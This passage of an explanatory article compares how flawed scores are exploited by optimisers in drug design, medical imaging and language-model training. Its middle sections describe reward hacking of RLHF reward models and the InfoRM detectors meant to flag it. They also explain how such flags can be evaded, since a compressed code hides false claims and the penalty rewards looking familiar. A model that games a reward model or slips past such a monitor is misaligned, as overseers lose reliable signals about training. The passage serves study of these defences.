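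Making the output more normal doesn't solve the problem either. Sobieski and colleagues think their correction for faulty hands is a promising way to keep medical images anatomically consistent. It should help with impossible anatomy, but a patient's tumour is also a departure from normal anatomy. The correction could therefore remove a real tumour from an image, which is as dangerous as adding a false one.

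### Responses that please the reward model

Developers often train language models against a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response, based on a large set of human comparisons. As in drug design, the optimiser can find responses that the reward model overrates, such as repetitive or needlessly cautious ones. This is called reward hacking, a term that *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* also uses when molecule generators exploit a flawed score.

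Yuchun Miao and colleagues looked for such responses inside the reward model in *InfoRM* (2024). Their reward model compresses each response x into a short random code s and computes the reward from the code alone. Training minimises

−log σ(r(s₁) − r(s₂)) + β · KL(p(s|x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where s₁ is the code of the response that people preferred, s₂ is the code of the other, r is the reward, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The second term, applied to both responses, charges for every bit of information the code keeps. Features that don't help to predict preferences should therefore drop out, which gives the optimiser fewer irrelevant ones to exploit.

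Miao and colleagues found that when training began to go wrong, groups of responses appeared in the code space far from those the model gave before reinforcement learning. Their Cluster Separation Index measures this. It groups the new responses by code, finds the distance from each group's centre to the nearest earlier response, and adds up the distances weighted by group size. If 900 responses lie 0.1 away and 100 lie 8 away, the index is 90 + 800 = 890, almost all of it from the smaller group. An operator can stop training if the index rises suddenly. The index applies to a whole batch, not to single responses.

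The successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), computes the Mahalanobis distance of each response's code from the earlier codes. It reports the share of responses that are outliers and subtracts a distance penalty from the reward. Developers more commonly penalise a model for changing the probabilities of its words, which limits every kind of change. The new penalty allows any wording that receives a familiar code, so the model has more room to improve. In the paper's experiments across several language models, reward-hacked responses were outliers, and the penalty reduced reward hacking.

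The drawback of the extra freedom is that the code deliberately discards information. A response with a false claim that human raters didn't notice may get the same code as an accurate one, and then neither the reward nor the flag can separate them. Once the penalty is part of the reward, a fall in the share of outliers is no longer good evidence by itself, because training directly rewards that fall. Borji's image search evaded a Mahalanobis detector completely under similar conditions. Language-model training is a less direct attack, because it starts from ordinary responses and usually can't follow gradients through the detector. Finding out whether that difference is enough requires judging the responses independently, which Miao and colleagues did largely with another language model.

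### Which flags faced a search, and which faced reality

| Method | What it examines | Could the search respond to it? | How researchers checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability domain in the reward | Fingerprints and simple properties | Yes | Computed measures, and chemists' opinions on one data set |
| Unfamiliarity | How well a network rebuilds the molecule | No, it screened a library | Laboratory tests |
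| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | Probability under the original generator | Yes | Simulated ground truth |
| Pasting details into brain scans | What the scanner can't measure | No | Visual inspection of constructed scans |
| Cluster Separation Index | The reward model's code | No | Mostly another language model's judgement |
| Outlier penalty | The reward model's code | Yes | Mostly another language model's judgement |

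The flag with laboratory evidence was not tested against an optimiser that could respond to it, and the flags that were have been checked only by computation or opinion. An informative experiment would let a search respond to the flag as it optimises, then make and test a random sample of the designs that pass, along with some that fail. Testing the rejected designs would show whether the flag discards good molecules.

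Such an experiment would be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the accepted designs are faulty, a laboratory would have to make and test 299 of them and find no faults. If the search then changed, or was updated with the results, the laboratory would have to start again.
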